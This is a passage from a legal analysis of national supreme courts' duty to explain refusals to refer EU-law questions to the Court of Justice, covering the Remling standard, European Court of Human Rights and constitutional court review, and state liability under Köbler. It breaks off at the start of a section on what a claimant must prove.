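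The workload argument is therefore weak where a court need only write a sentence saying that the question is irrelevant, or cite an earlier ruling. It is stronger where a court claims that the answer is obvious, because the court must then write a longer explanation and look beyond its own country. Lorenzo Scarcella, a researcher at the University of Luxembourg, told Courthouse News that showing that an answer is obvious could still be demanding. But if a court struggles to explain why an answer is obvious, that is some evidence that it is not. Referring the question instead would also delay the case far longer than writing the explanation.

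### Stock phrases

A court can also comply cheaply by pasting the same sentence into every refusal. The Dutch pilot shows what this might look like. In 2020 the Council of State summarily dismissed 3,448 appeals by foreign nationals. Marseille and colleagues counted the reasons it gave, and the last column below applies the *Remling* standard to them, assuming that the appellant had relied on EU law:

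| Reason given | Dismissals | Would it justify not referring? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,965 | No |
| The Council of State has already answered this legal question, in a ruling it cites | 789 | Only if the cited ruling shows that an exception applies |
| The appellant left unchallenged a separate ground that is enough to support the judgment | 39 | Probably, because the question is then irrelevant |
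| The appeal contains hardly any concrete criticism of the judgment | 561 | No |
| A short explanation written for the case | 94 | Depends on the explanation |

In the most common stock reason, the Council of State cited its own case law rather than the Court of Justice's, so the reason only resembles *acte éclairé*. Another stock reason, that the criticism of the judgment is weak, is not an exception to the duty to refer. The Council of State drafted these sentences before *Consorzio* and for another purpose, but they show that a court can give a reason, and even a citation, without explaining why it need not refer.

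The pilot also gave explanations in the wrong cases. Staff reported that badly argued appeals often received a stock reason, whereas well-argued ones fitted none of the categories and got a bare dismissal. Only 21% of the lawyers who responded agreed with a favourable statement about the stock sentences. More than 70% of respondents at the Council of State thought it chose consistently between forms of ruling, compared with fewer than 20% of the lawyers.

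If 50 appellants raise a question that the Court of Justice has already answered, a national court can properly dispose of all 50 appeals with the same citation. But *Remling* requires reasons adapted to the facts and law of the dispute, so a sentence that would fit equally well if the appellant had raised a different question is not enough. "The answer is clear from the case-law" is inadequate unless the court identifies the case-law and states the answer.

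### After the judgment

Before the *Remling* ruling, Sacha Prechal, a former judge at the Court of Justice, told Courthouse News that judges should not need to spell everything out, because the procedure or context might already show why they had not referred. Under *Remling*, courts may keep their explanations short but must state them explicitly. The Dutch justice ministry said in March 2026 that it was assessing the ruling's implications.

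Those implications extend beyond immigration. Article 91(2) was modelled on a power of the Dutch Supreme Court, the Hoge Raad, which used the current version of that power in 104 of its 276 civil rulings in 2025. *Remling* applies to any Supreme Court case in which a party relies on EU law. An advocate general may already have given the Supreme Court a reasoned opinion. It is uncertain whether citing that opinion would be enough to explain a refusal to refer, because the Court of Justice dealt only with adopting a lower court's reasons.

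In Italy, fear of personal liability has pushed judges towards referring. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) summarizes *Centro Petroli Roma*, a dispute over a fuel company's warehouse licence. The Italian Council of State thought the national rules were compatible with EU law but made a second reference in the same case, partly because its judges might have been personally liable under national law if they refused. On 11 June 2026 the Court of Justice repeated that a court must explain why an answer is obvious. It added that judges who give reasons for not referring cannot be personally liable merely for refusing to refer. They can still be liable in exceptional cases, such as a serious violation of the law or arbitrary conduct.

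A.M.'s case went back to the Dutch Council of State, which had told the Court of Justice that the answer was clear. On 4 June 2026 the Court decided *Safi*, a reference from the District Court of The Hague about a Moroccan mother with a Dutch child. The Dutch authorities had refused her a right of residence because she already had one in Spain. The Court held that a right to live in Spain does not by itself rule out a right to live in the Netherlands, and that the authorities must first consider the family's life together and the child's best interests. *Safi* suggests that the law on parents with Spanish permits was less settled than the Council of State supposed, although a ruling from 2026 cannot show what was obvious in 2023. It does not settle who must prove what, which was the question A.M. wanted referred. If the Council of State decides not to refer that question, it has to explain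 which ruling answers it.

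## Arbitrary refusals before human rights and constitutional courts

If a court of last instance explains its refusal to refer a question poorly or not at all, a party can still complain to the European Court of Human Rights (ECHR) in Strasbourg or, in some EU countries, to the national constitutional court. The ECHR applies the European Convention on Human Rights to the 46 states that have joined it. Both courts ask whether the refusal was arbitrary, which is a narrower question than whether the court of last instance should have made a reference.

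### What counts as arbitrary in Strasbourg

Article 6 of the Convention gives everyone the right to a fair hearing when a court decides on their civil rights and obligations or on a criminal charge. It does not include a right to a reference. But a refusal can still make a hearing unfair. The former European Commission of Human Rights accepted this in 1993 for refusals that appeared arbitrary, as Nilsson, in *Why National Courts Must Explain Non-Referral* (2026), recounts. According to the ECHR registry, the judges now regard a refusal as arbitrary in any of three situations:

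- The rules allowed no exception to the duty to refer. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union may declare an EU regulation invalid, so a national court that did so on its own authority would be an example.
- The court relied on a ground that the rules do not recognize, such as its heavy caseload.
- The court did not give proper reasons.

So far, applicants have won only when the reasons for a refusal were missing or inadequate. The registry's list, updated in February 2026, has 24 cases. The judges found a violation in seven, found no violation in five and rejected 12 as inadmissible. Nilsson adds an eighth violation, *Baltic Master v. Lithuania* (2019).

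The European Court of Human Rights does not check whether a court's reasons for refusing to refer a question were correct. A supreme court that explains its refusal by wrongly saying that a directive's meaning is obvious may therefore breach EU law without violating the Convention.

Article 6 also leaves out many disputes in which EU law matters. The Strasbourg court does not treat a decision about a foreigner's right to stay as one about civil rights, so A.M., the applicant in *Remling*, could not have used this route. Public authorities cannot use it either, and Nilsson found them to be the third most common category of party seeking a reference in Sweden.

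### From *Ullens de Schooten* to *Georgiou*

The modern case-law begins with *Ullens de Schooten and Rezabek v. Belgium* (2011). The applicants lost, but the European Court of Human Rights held that a court of last instance must explain a refusal to refer in terms of the three CILFIT exceptions. The Court of Justice imposed a similar duty only a decade later, in *Consorzio*.

The European Court of Human Rights first found a violation of this kind in *Dhahbi v. Italy* (2014), where the Court of Cassation had ignored the applicant's request. The judgment established that ignoring such a request is enough for a violation, whatever the correct answer to the question. A year later, in *Schipani*, the European Court found that the Court of Cassation had done the same again. Judge Krzysztof Wojtyczek wrote separately that the European Court was stricter about missing reasons on EU law than in other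 fields, including criminal law, and had not justified the difference.

In *Baydar v. the Netherlands* (2018), the Strasbourg court found no violation where the Dutch Supreme Court had dismissed an appeal with summary reasoning, under a provision much like the one at issue in *Remling*. It accepted that a supreme court may dismiss an appeal by citing the relevant provision if the case raises no legal issue of fundamental importance. The Dutch Council of State later relied on *Baydar* to defend its own standard text.

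Two judgments from April 2019 show how much the outcome can depend on the details of a case. In *Harisch v. Germany*, the judges accepted a brief refusal because a lower court in the same case had already explained in detail why it would not refer. In *Baltic Master*, a company had made a very specific request, and Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court answered that the meaning of EU law was obvious. The judges found a violation because the Lithuanian court had not explained why.

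In *Sanofi Pasteur v. France* (2020), a vaccine maker facing a claim for injury after hepatitis B vaccination had asked the French Court of Cassation for a reference in precise terms. The Court of Cassation replied only that there was no need for one. The European Court of Human Rights could not tell which exception the Court of Cassation had in mind, or whether it had considered the exceptions at all, and found a violation. Krommendijk (2020) counted the case as the fourth of its kind.

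In *Georgiou v. Greece* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights heard a complaint from Andreas Georgiou, who had headed the Greek statistical office. In November 2010 he sent revised figures for the 2009 deficit to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, without first showing them to his own board. A Greek appeal court convicted him of breach of duty and gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence. He argued before the Court of Cassation that the European Statistics Code of Practice gave him "sole responsibility" for releasing statistics, and he asked the court to refer the question of what that principle meant if it had any doubt. The Court of Cassation rejected his appeal in June 2018 without mentioning the request.

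The Greek government told the Strasbourg judges that Georgiou had asked for a reference only in case of doubt, and that the Court of Cassation had no doubt. The judges rejected this defence because the Court of Cassation had not given that reason, or any other, for refusing the request. They found a violation and took the new step of saying that Greece should reopen the case if Georgiou asked.

### *Gondert* and *De Simone*

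The European Court of Human Rights' *Gondert v. Germany* (2025) began with a pension dispute. Heinz-Günter Gondert, a lawyer born in 1949, was a partner in the German office of a British law firm until he retired in 2014. Under a scheme the firm adopted in 2008, partners born after April 1950 were entitled to five years of annuity payments, but Gondert got three. He sued for the other two years, worth at least £552,000, and argued that the firm had discriminated against him because of his age. He relied on a British statute that implemented an EU directive on equal treatment at work.

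A regional court in Frankfurt agreed with him in 2014, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2016. The Court of Appeal accepted that the firm had treated him less favourably than younger partners, but held that the directive allowed this and refused permission for a further appeal. Gondert then asked the Federal Court of Justice for permission to appeal and, for the first time in the case, for a reference. He drafted four questions about the directive.

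In October 2018 the Federal Court of Justice refused permission in a few lines. It found that the case did not meet the statutory conditions, and added that it had "also examined the question of an obligation to refer". It did not state what it had concluded or why. Gondert complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which declined to hear the complaint in February 2021 and gave no reasons.

In Strasbourg, the German government argued that the refusal of permission already explained why the Federal Court of Justice had not made a reference. Under German case-law, a case has "fundamental significance", and so qualifies for permission, if it will very probably need a reference. The government argued that by finding no such significance, the court had also found that it did not need to refer. It added that the court had thought the four questions irrelevant, and that a duty to write fuller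 reasons would slow a court with a growing caseload.

The judges acknowledged the strain on supreme courts but held that a court refusing permission to appeal and rejecting a request for a reference must at least indicate which of the three CILFIT exceptions it relies on. They found nothing in the 2018 decision to suggest that the request was rejected because the question was irrelevant. The Federal Court of Justice had not adopted the Court of Appeal's reasons either, and the Court of Appeal had never considered a reference. The judges therefore found a violation in their judgment of 16 December 2025, which became final on 16 March 2026, eight days before *Remling*.

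They set a low standard. They wrote that such a refusal need not necessarily be more detailed, so one sentence saying that the questions could not affect the outcome would probably have been enough.

The same seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights rejected another complaint against Germany, *De Simone v. Germany* (2025), on 2 December 2025, the day they adopted *Gondert*. The applicant, Claudio De Simone, was an Italian researcher who had invented a probiotic containing eight strains of bacteria. His former company won a judgment in Rome for the return of its rights over the strains, which a German institute was storing, and sought to enforce it in Germany. De Simone opposed enforcement under the EU regulation on judgments from other member states. In his final appeal he formulated a specific question but presented it as one for Germany's Federal Court of Justice to answer. He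 first complained about the lack of a reference before the Federal Constitutional Court, after the Federal Court of Justice had ruled.

The Federal Court of Justice had dismissed De Simone's appeal as inadmissible, and a court that dismisses an appeal on procedural grounds usually does not have to explain why it made no reference. The Strasbourg judges did not decide the case on that basis. They noted that the German court had spent three of the six pages of its decision on his main arguments, so it had considered the substance and could have made a reference. De Simone lost because he had not requested one; the judges held that disputing a lower court's interpretation of EU law does not amount to a request.

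A litigant who wants to complain in Strasbourg must therefore expressly ask the court of last instance for a reference and explain why it needs an answer from the Court of Justice. In *John v. Germany* (2007), the applicant had drafted a question for the appeal court but did not ask the higher courts for a reference, and his complaint failed.

### What successful applicants received

Gondert claimed the £552,000, a further €20,000 for non-financial harm, and about €171,000 in legal costs. The judges awarded him €3,000 for non-financial harm and €2,000 for costs, but saw no causal link between the missing reasons and the lost pension. This is hard to dispute, because a properly explained refusal would also have left him without the pension. To recover that loss, he would need to claim damages from the state under EU law, and such a claim has its own conditions.

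Sanofi Pasteur received no damages because the European Court of Human Rights considered the finding of a violation sufficient. Georgiou claimed no money and told the court that reopening the case was what mattered to him. According to *Passer par Strasbourg pour aller à Luxembourg ?*, a French commentary on the judgment, *Georgiou* was the first such violation for which the court called for reopening. But it called only for proceedings in which the Greek Court of Cassation would examine his request, and the Greek judges could still refuse it if they explained why.

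The Strasbourg court cannot itself overturn a national judgment. It did not call on Germany to reopen Gondert's case, so the 2018 decision remained in force even though he won.

### Two different triggers

De Simone would have been in a stronger position under EU law. He had relied on an EU regulation, which is all that the Court of Justice of the European Union requires under *Remling*. The two courts have different aims. The Strasbourg judges want litigants to know that a court has heard and answered them, and if a litigant made no request, there is none to answer. The Court of Justice protects the system of references, which does not depend on requests.

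| | Article 6 of the Convention | EU law after *Remling* |
|---|---|---|
| When a court owes reasons | A party has expressly asked for a reference and explained why it is necessary | A party relies on EU law, or the court can or must raise it without being asked |
| Disputes covered | Civil rights and obligations, and criminal charges | Any dispute to which EU law applies |
| Minimum explanation | Enough to identify the exception, which readers may have to infer from the rest of the judgment | Specific and concrete reasons why the exception applies |
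| Where a party can complain | Strasbourg, after trying every national remedy | Nowhere directly, since the Court of Justice hears no such complaints |

The last row shows a limit on the practical value of the broader EU duty. Someone in De Simone's position now has a right to an explanation under EU law, but if the national court gives none, neither European court will uphold a complaint about it. Nilsson objects that a duty tied to requests lets courts of last instance stay silent in cases where they had to consider a reference on their own initiative. *Remling* closes that gap in EU law, but a party still needs a national court willing to enforce the duty.

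### The right to one's lawful judge

Germany has such a court, at least in principle. Under Article 101 of its constitution, the Basic Law, nobody may be removed from the jurisdiction of their lawful judge. In 1986, the Federal Constitutional Court decided that the Court of Justice is a lawful judge for questions that German courts must refer to it. A German court that wrongly decides not to refer such a question may therefore have deprived the parties of their lawful judge, and they can bring a constitutional complaint.

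Not every wrongful non-referral is enough. The Federal Constitutional Court does not want to act as a general appeal court for references, and intervenes only if the handling of the duty was "manifestly untenable". Lacchi, in *Review by Constitutional Courts of the Obligation of National Courts* (2015), sets out its three categories. The examples here are invented variations on the mattress dispute:

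- **Fundamental disregard of the duty.** The court has doubts about EU law but does not consider a reference at all. A judge might write that the hygiene exclusion is unclear and then settle its meaning without mentioning Article 267.
- **Deliberate deviation.** The court knowingly departs from the case-law of the Court of Justice without making a reference. A judge might decide that the slewo ruling was wrong and refuse a refund for an unwrapped mattress.
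- **Incomplete case-law.** The Court of Justice has not ruled on the question, or has not fully answered it, and the national court adopts a reading to which another is clearly preferable. A judge might hold that no buyer can ever return an unwrapped pillow, although what the slewo ruling said about cleaning and resale points strongly the other way.

The two Senates of the Federal Constitutional Court applied Article 101 differently in 2010. In *Honeywell*, the Second Senate looked for an error of substance, asking whether the labour court's answer on EU law was justifiable. It was, so the complaint failed. Less than two months later, the First Senate looked for an error of procedure, asking how the national court had dealt with its duty to refer. That court's judgment did not discuss the duty, and the First Senate found a violation. A court that guessed the right answer without considering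 a reference would probably have passed the Second Senate's test but failed the First's.

Gondert's complaint went to the First Senate. Under the approach it took in 2010, he seems to have had a good case, since the Federal Court of Justice had mentioned the duty to refer but had not explained why it did not apply. The Federal Constitutional Court turned his complaint away without giving reasons, as German law allows, so nobody outside the court can tell why he failed. It did the same with De Simone's complaint. Both men objected to this in Strasbourg, where the judges held that a constitutional court may decline a complaint without giving reasons if the complaint raises no question of fundamental importance.

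### Other constitutional courts

The Czech Constitutional Court also relies on the right to a lawful judge, but it focuses on the reasons courts give for not referring. In *Pfizer* (2009), it found a violation because the Supreme Administrative Court had treated the meaning of EU law as obvious without addressing the complainant's argument, which proposed a different reading and pointed out that Swedish courts followed it. Merely asserting that there is no doubt, or reciting the exceptions to the duty to refer, is not enough. Slovenia's Constitutional Court similarly held in 2013, under the right to judicial protection, that a refusal must contain enough reasoning for the constitutional judges to check whether the conditions for not referring were met.

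In Spain, complainants rely on the right to effective judicial protection, and the outcome depends largely on whether the national court set aside or applied a Spanish statute. In 2004 the Constitutional Court upheld a complaint against a court that had set aside a Spanish statute as contrary to EU law without making a reference, although other Spanish courts had seen no conflict. If a court instead applies the statute and declares that it has no doubts, a complaint normally fails. The main exception is when the Court of Justice has already found the statute incompatible with EU law. Lacchi questions this approach, because under EU law the duty to refer does not depend on whether a court is about to set aside a national statute.

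Austria's Constitutional Court applied a stricter test, treating any breach of the duty to refer as a violation, however minor. But Lacchi found in 2015 that it could review only administrative bodies, not the ordinary or administrative courts.

### Setting the decision aside

A constitutional court can overturn the decision itself, which neither the Strasbourg court nor a judge awarding damages can do. The case then reopens, and the complainant may still win what they originally sued for. If the Federal Constitutional Court had overturned the 2018 decision, the Federal Court of Justice would have had to reconsider Gondert's request, and his claim to the pension would have survived. A damages award leaves the judgment in place, and the taxpayer pays for its consequences. Lacchi also sees an advantage in timing, because a constitutional court can sometimes correct the refusal before the loss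 occurs.

A successful complaint does not guarantee a reference, because the national court may again refuse to refer the question and give better reasons. Many EU countries have no constitutional complaint of this kind, and those that have one apply different tests, so two people with the same grievance under the same directive can get different results.

It is also not obvious that EU law allows this review. The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a higher court may not stop a lower court from making a reference, because the decision belongs to the judge hearing the case. This could imply that a constitutional court may not demand a reference either. Lacchi answers that the purpose of those rulings is to make EU law effective by getting questions to Luxembourg, and that a constitutional court serves the same purpose when it overturns an arbitrary refusal. Her reading is persuasive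 because requiring a judge to make a reference interferes less with the system of references than forbidding one.

### The well-phrased wrong refusal

In *When National Courts Say No* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Peter Hilpold fears that *Gondert* will become "a blueprint for better-worded refusals". He argues that the CILFIT exceptions are easy to cite and that there is no reliable way to check that a court has applied them correctly.

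Gondert himself would probably have lost in Strasbourg if the Federal Court of Justice had written that his questions were irrelevant. That ground would have been surprising, because the Court of Appeal had dismissed his claim by interpreting the same directive that his questions were about. The Strasbourg court would not have required the German judges to defend it, though they might have been able to, since the protection for partners in such firms came only from the British statute and not from the directive.

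The Strasbourg judges could close this gap only by deciding for themselves how clear EU law was. They have no authority over its meaning and cannot make a reference, so they would end up answering a question that the applicant wanted the Court of Justice to answer. Lacchi suggests that even their present review of reasons interferes with the reference procedure and could undermine the autonomy of EU law. The limit on their review is therefore deliberate, although it disadvantages applicants who have received a false reason.

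Careful wording also protects a court less than the objection implies. In *Baltic Master*, the Lithuanian judges named a recognized exception, but the European Court of Human Rights still ruled against Lithuania because they had not explained it in reply to a specific request. It is unclear how that judgment fits with *Gondert*, where the Strasbourg court required only that the exception be named. The lower standard may apply only when a court is deciding whether to allow an appeal. Wording helps even less before a constitutional court. A German court that deliberately departs from a ruling of the Court of Justice has acted untenably however well it words its reasons, and a Czech court must engage with a party's rival reading.

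There is some evidence that this kind of review affects whether courts refer questions, as well as how they justify refusals. According to Lacchi, Czech courts of last instance made references more often after *Pfizer*, and they cited the CILFIT exceptions when they refused. However, the Czech Republic had joined the EU only in 2004, so references would probably have become more common anyway.

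## State liability for a court's failure to refer

Heinz-Günter Gondert won his case in Strasbourg but still did not get his pension. EU law lets people claim damages for that kind of loss from the state whose court made the mistake. The Court of Justice first recognized such claims in 2003, in a case that the claimant lost. In September 2026 it explained how a failure to refer affects them.

### Professor Köbler's increment

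The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Gerhard Köbler v Republik Österreich* (2003) concerned a supplement to a professor's salary. Köbler had taught at Innsbruck since March 1986. Austria paid a special increment to professors who had served 15 years at Austrian universities. When Köbler applied for it in February 1996, he had served 15 years only if his time at universities in other member states counted. He argued that excluding those years indirectly discriminated against people who had worked abroad.

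In October 1997 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court referred the question to the Court of Justice, as a court of last instance should, and told it that the increment was an ordinary part of salary and not a loyalty bonus. In January 1998 the Court of Justice held in a German case, *Schöning-Kougebetopoulou*, that a pay rule based on length of service was likely to breach the free movement of workers if it ignored comparable public service in another member state. In March the Court of Justice's registrar sent this judgment to the Austrian court and asked whether it still needed an answer. The Austrian judges told the parties that they provisionally thought the judgment settled the point in Köbler's favour.

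On 24 June 1998 the Austrian judges withdrew the reference and ruled against Köbler. They had changed their view of Austrian law and now considered the increment a loyalty bonus. They also read *Schöning-Kougebetopoulou* as accepting that a loyalty bonus could justify unequal treatment. The Court of Justice had not decided that point. The German rule in that case rewarded service with several employers, so it could not be a loyalty bonus, and the Court did not need to decide whether a genuine one would be lawful.

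Köbler sued Austria for the increments he had missed. The Regional Civil Court in Vienna heard the claim and asked the Court of Justice whether a state could be liable for a judgment of its supreme court.

### Why a state answers for its highest courts

Austria, France and the United Kingdom said that it could not. Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission accepted liability in principle but wanted strict limits on it. The Court of Justice held that a state could be liable, and its argument has four steps:

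1. A state must compensate individuals for damage that it causes them by breaching EU law. The Court had held this since *Francovich* in 1991.
2. It does not matter which authority committed the breach. International law treats a state as a single entity, whether the fault lies with its legislature, its executive or its judges, and all of them must comply with EU law.
3. A court of last instance is the last body before which people can assert their EU rights. If it infringes those rights, normally nobody can correct the error afterwards.
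4. Without a claim for damages, people in that position would have no legal protection at all, so they must be able to claim.

The Court added that the duty to refer itself exists partly to stop courts of last instance from infringing individuals' rights.

France and the United Kingdom objected to treating courts like other authorities. Somebody who disagrees with a ministry can go to court, but a final judgment is supposed to end the dispute, a principle lawyers call *res judicata*. The British government warned that liability would leave litigants "perpetually uncertain as to where they stood".

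The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that a damages claim does not change the earlier judgment. The claim has a different purpose and may involve different parties, and a successful claimant receives money from the state. This is a good answer where the original opponent was a private company, because the company keeps whatever it won. It is less complete in Köbler's own case. His original opponent was an Austrian minister, so a successful claim would have made Austria pay roughly what its supreme court had said it did not owe.

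The British government also argued that liability would threaten judges' independence. The Court answered that the state would pay, not the judge. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since restricted judges' personal liability too, in *Centro Petroli Roma*. This protection weakens the deterrent, because judges who wrongly decide not to refer a question pay none of the damages.

Another objection was that courts would lose authority if claimants could prove in later proceedings that a final decision was wrong. The Court thought that a right to compensation might improve the legal system and so strengthen judges' authority in the long run, but it offered no evidence for this prediction. It did point out that most member states already accepted liability for judicial decisions in some form, usually with tight restrictions, and that the European Court of Human Rights could order compensation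 for the errors of supreme courts.

Several governments asked which court could hear such a claim. The Court left this to each state but held that the lack of a suitable court did not rule out liability. The United Kingdom and Austria also argued that the EU should then be liable on the same terms for its own judges' mistakes, but the Court did not reply to this point. Austria thought such liability impossible because the Court of Justice would have to rule on damage it had caused itself.

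### Three conditions, and why Köbler lost

A claimant must meet the same three conditions as somebody harmed by a legislature or a ministry:

- The state breached a rule whose purpose is to give rights to individuals.
- The breach was sufficiently serious.
- The breach directly caused the claimant's loss.

For courts of last instance, a breach is sufficiently serious only in the "exceptional case" where the court has manifestly infringed the law. Germany had wanted claimants to show that the judges' reading was indefensible and also intentional. The Netherlands had wanted liability only for a manifest and serious breach of the duty to refer. The Court of Justice adopted neither proposal. It told national courts to consider all the circumstances, including:

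- how clear and precise the rule was;
- whether the breach was intentional;
- whether the mistake was excusable;
- what position an EU institution had taken, if any;
- whether the court had broken its duty to refer.

A failure to refer is therefore one of several factors in deciding whether a breach is serious enough for State liability, but a breach is always serious enough if the decision manifestly contradicts the Court's case-law.

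National courts normally apply these conditions themselves, but the Court of Justice had all the facts and decided Köbler's case directly. The rules on free movement of workers plainly gave him rights, and the Austrian judges had infringed those rights even if the increment was a loyalty bonus. The increment discouraged professors from working abroad. It also did not encourage loyalty to any one university, because Austrian universities compete for professors, who could move between them without losing it. The Court also found that the Austrian judges should have maintained their reference, since no ruling had settled whether a loyalty bonus could justify such an obstacle.

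Köbler still lost, because the infringement was not manifest. EU legislation did not expressly cover loyalty bonuses, the Court's case-law had not settled the question, and the answer was not obvious. The failure to refer did not make the infringement manifest, since the Austrian judges had withdrawn their question only because they misread *Schöning-Kougebetopoulou*.

Advocate General Léger had reached the opposite conclusion in his Opinion, that the Austrian court's error could make the state liable, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The facts give his view some support. The Austrian judges had recognized that they needed an answer from the Court of Justice and had told the parties that the new case-law seemed to favour Köbler. They then reclassified the increment, which raised a new question of EU law, and answered that question themselves.

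The judgment makes it difficult to claim damages for a failure to refer, because the more doubtful a question is, the stronger the duty to refer it and the weaker the claim if the court gets it wrong. Köbler proved that the Austrian judges had to refer by showing that the answer was open, but this also made their mistake excusable. A claimant has a stronger case where earlier rulings clearly supported one answer and the court chose another.

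### National laws that set a higher bar

States could have made even those claims impossible by adding conditions of their own, as Italy did in its law on judges' liability. *The Court confirms that a Member State is liable for damage* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2006) describes how that law came before the Court in *Traghetti del Mediterraneo*. In 1981 a ferry company of that name sued a competitor, Tirrenia, alleging that public subsidies had allowed Tirrenia to undercut it on routes from mainland Italy to Sardinia and Sicily, contrary to the competition rules. The company lost in three courts, the last being the Court of Cassation, and went into liquidation. Its administrator then sued Italy, arguing that the Court of Cassation had misread Community law and should have made a reference.

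An Italian statute from 1988 excluded liability for any damage that resulted from a court's interpretation of the law or its assessment of facts and evidence. In other cases, it allowed claims only for intentional fault or serious misconduct.

The Court of Justice rejected the exclusion because interpreting law and assessing evidence are central to what judges do. Manifest errors are likely to arise in that work, so excluding liability for them would leave the right to damages with no practical effect. This matters especially for a wrongful non-referral, where the complaint is that a court interpreted EU law itself when it should have referred the question.

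The limit to intent and serious misconduct failed for a different reason. National law may define how serious an infringement must be, but it may not require more than a manifest infringement. If a supreme court overlooks a ruling that settles the case and decides the opposite, the infringement is manifest but unintended. A claimant who had to prove intent would lose, and would also need evidence of what the judges were thinking, which is hard to get because deliberations are normally secret. To prove a manifest infringement, a claimant can compare the judgment with the law as it then stood.

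Italy was slow to solve the problem. Agence Europe's *Court finds against Italy on civil liability in EU law breaches* (2011) reports that on 24 November 2011, more than five years after *Traghetti*, the Court of Justice found the statute contrary to EU law.

Portuguese law created a different obstacle by requiring claimants first to get the harmful judgment set aside. In its 2015 judgment in the Air Atlantis case, the Court held that a state may not require this where setting the judgment aside is practically impossible, as it usually is for a decision of a supreme court.

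The same issue arose outside the EU in *Dartride AS v the Norwegian State*, when a Norwegian appeal court asked the EFTA Court whether the state could be liable for judicial decisions. The EFTA Court interprets the agreement that extends most single market law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. On 5 June 2025 it adopted the *Köbler* approach, under which a state is liable only for a manifest infringement by a court of last instance. It also held that a state may not exclude liability generally by requiring, for example, that the decision first be quashed or amended, or that an official be convicted of a crime in connection with it.

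According to the EFTA Court, a decision counts as one of last instance if the claimant has exhausted every domestic remedy against it. This helps claimants who have used all their appeals, but suggests that those who fail to appeal will have a harder time. The ruling also shows that liability does not depend on a duty to refer. The provision that allows Norwegian courts to ask the EFTA Court for an opinion has no express equivalent of the "shall" in Article 267, yet Norway can still be liable if its highest court manifestly misapplies the law.

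### The Romanian farmer

Austria argued in *Köbler* that individuals cannot claim damages for a breach of the duty to refer because the duty gives them no rights. The Court of Justice did not need to settle this point to decide the case. The point arose again in Case C-163/24, one of the two cases that the Court decided on 8 September 2026.

In 2007 a Romanian farmer applied for EU aid for 264.71 hectares. The authorities checked the land, found only 180.62 hectares eligible, and rejected his application. He challenged the decision and lost. In 2012 the Court of Appeal in Bucharest refused to ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the regulation on checking such claims. He then sued Romania for damages, and the case eventually reached the same Court of Appeal. This time it asked the Court of Justice whether a misreading of the farm-aid rules, together with a refusal to refer, could meet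 the *Köbler* conditions (Lympikis, *State Liability for Judicial Decisions Infringing EU Law*).

The Court of Justice held that a failure to refer cannot by itself make a state liable. The national court must also have breached another rule of EU law, one meant to give rights to individuals. The provision on identifying agricultural land precisely was not such a rule, because it was meant only to protect the EU's finances. A separate regulation allowed for excusable errors, but the farmer could not rely on it in his circumstances. His claim would therefore have failed however blatant the refusal to refer had been.

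This fits the function of the reference procedure, which the Court has never treated as a remedy belonging to the parties. It also fits *Köbler*, where the Court described the duty to refer as a means of protecting other rights. If a national court decides the question itself and still respects those rights, the litigant has lost nothing they were entitled to under EU law. A court that should have referred a question but answered it correctly therefore commits a breach for which nobody can claim damages under EU law.

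The ruling leaves a gap, because much EU legislation on subsidies, public spending and official controls determines whether people receive money but is not meant to give them rights. If a court of last instance misreads such a rule and refuses to refer the question, the person affected has no claim under *Köbler*, even if the error causes a heavy loss.

### The Air Atlantis employees

The employees in the other September 2026 case, C-293/24, could rely on a directive that protects workers when one business takes over another. After Air Atlantis closed in 1993, they argued that Portugal's national airline, Transportes Aéreos Portugueses (TAP), had taken on part of Air Atlantis's activities and therefore had to reinstate them. Portugal's Supreme Court disagreed on 25 February 2009 and refused to refer a question on the meaning of "transfer of a business".

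In 2015 the Court of Justice held that there had been a transfer and that the Portuguese Supreme Court should have made a reference. The Portuguese courts nevertheless dismissed the employees' claim for damages, partly on the ground that the Court of Justice had relied on case-law that did not exist in February 2009. The objection is right in principle, since judges cannot manifestly disregard rulings that do not yet exist. The case returned to the Supreme Court, which this time made a reference. Its first question concerned the case-law as it stood on 25 February 2009, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sprawa C-293/24, Ferreira da Silva e Brito i in* (2024), an official notice of the case.

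The Court of Justice of the European Union identified three factors that it called decisive:

- The solution it gave in 2015 was already apparent from rulings made before February 2009, and the Supreme Court had made a combination of errors in interpreting EU law.
- The Supreme Court departed from the guidance in those rulings without making a reference, although it had a duty to make one.
- It could not have been unaware that a reference already pending in Luxembourg concerned the very method it was using. This made the breach inexcusable.

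The Court's finding about the earlier rulings answers the hindsight objection and distinguishes the case from *Köbler*. The Austrian judges had wrongly answered a question that the case-law left open, whereas the Portuguese judges had gone against an answer that it already indicated. Failing to refer made the Portuguese court's error worse, because a reference was the only procedure through which it could have proposed a different reading.

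The Court's use of the pending reference is more surprising, because in *X and van Dijk* the Dutch Supreme Court could decide alone despite a pending reference. The two rulings are compatible if a pending reference on the same issue does not by itself create a duty to refer, but makes it harder to excuse a court that departs from earlier case-law. The words "could not have been unaware" also mean that the claimants do not have to prove what the Portuguese judges actually knew.

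It is harder to reconcile the 2026 ruling with the one from 2015. In 2015 the Court relied on disagreement among other courts to show that the Supreme Court should have referred the question. In 2026 it said that the answer had been apparent. If several courts disagreed about the meaning of a transfer, the answer can hardly have been apparent to all of them. The best explanation is probably that case-law can be clear even though some judges misread it. On that view, disagreement gives a supreme court reason not to trust its own contrary reading, but does not excuse that reading. Even so, a state defending a similar claim will surely argue that such disagreement makes a mistake excusable.

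The three cases compare as follows:

| | *Köbler* (2003) | Romanian farmer (2026) | Air Atlantis (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the rule give the claimant rights? | Yes, free movement of workers | No, it protected the EU's finances | Yes, protection of employees when a business changes hands |
| Was the breach sufficiently serious? | No, the case-law had left the question open | Irrelevant without such a right | Apparently, but the national court must verify this |
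| Did the breach cause the loss? | The Court did not need to decide | Irrelevant without such a right | The national court must decide |

The national court in the Air Atlantis case is the Portuguese Supreme Court, which must now judge its own decision of 2009.

### What a claimant must prove

If Gondert sued Germany under *Köbler* for his lost pension, he would have to prove much more than he did in Strasbourg.

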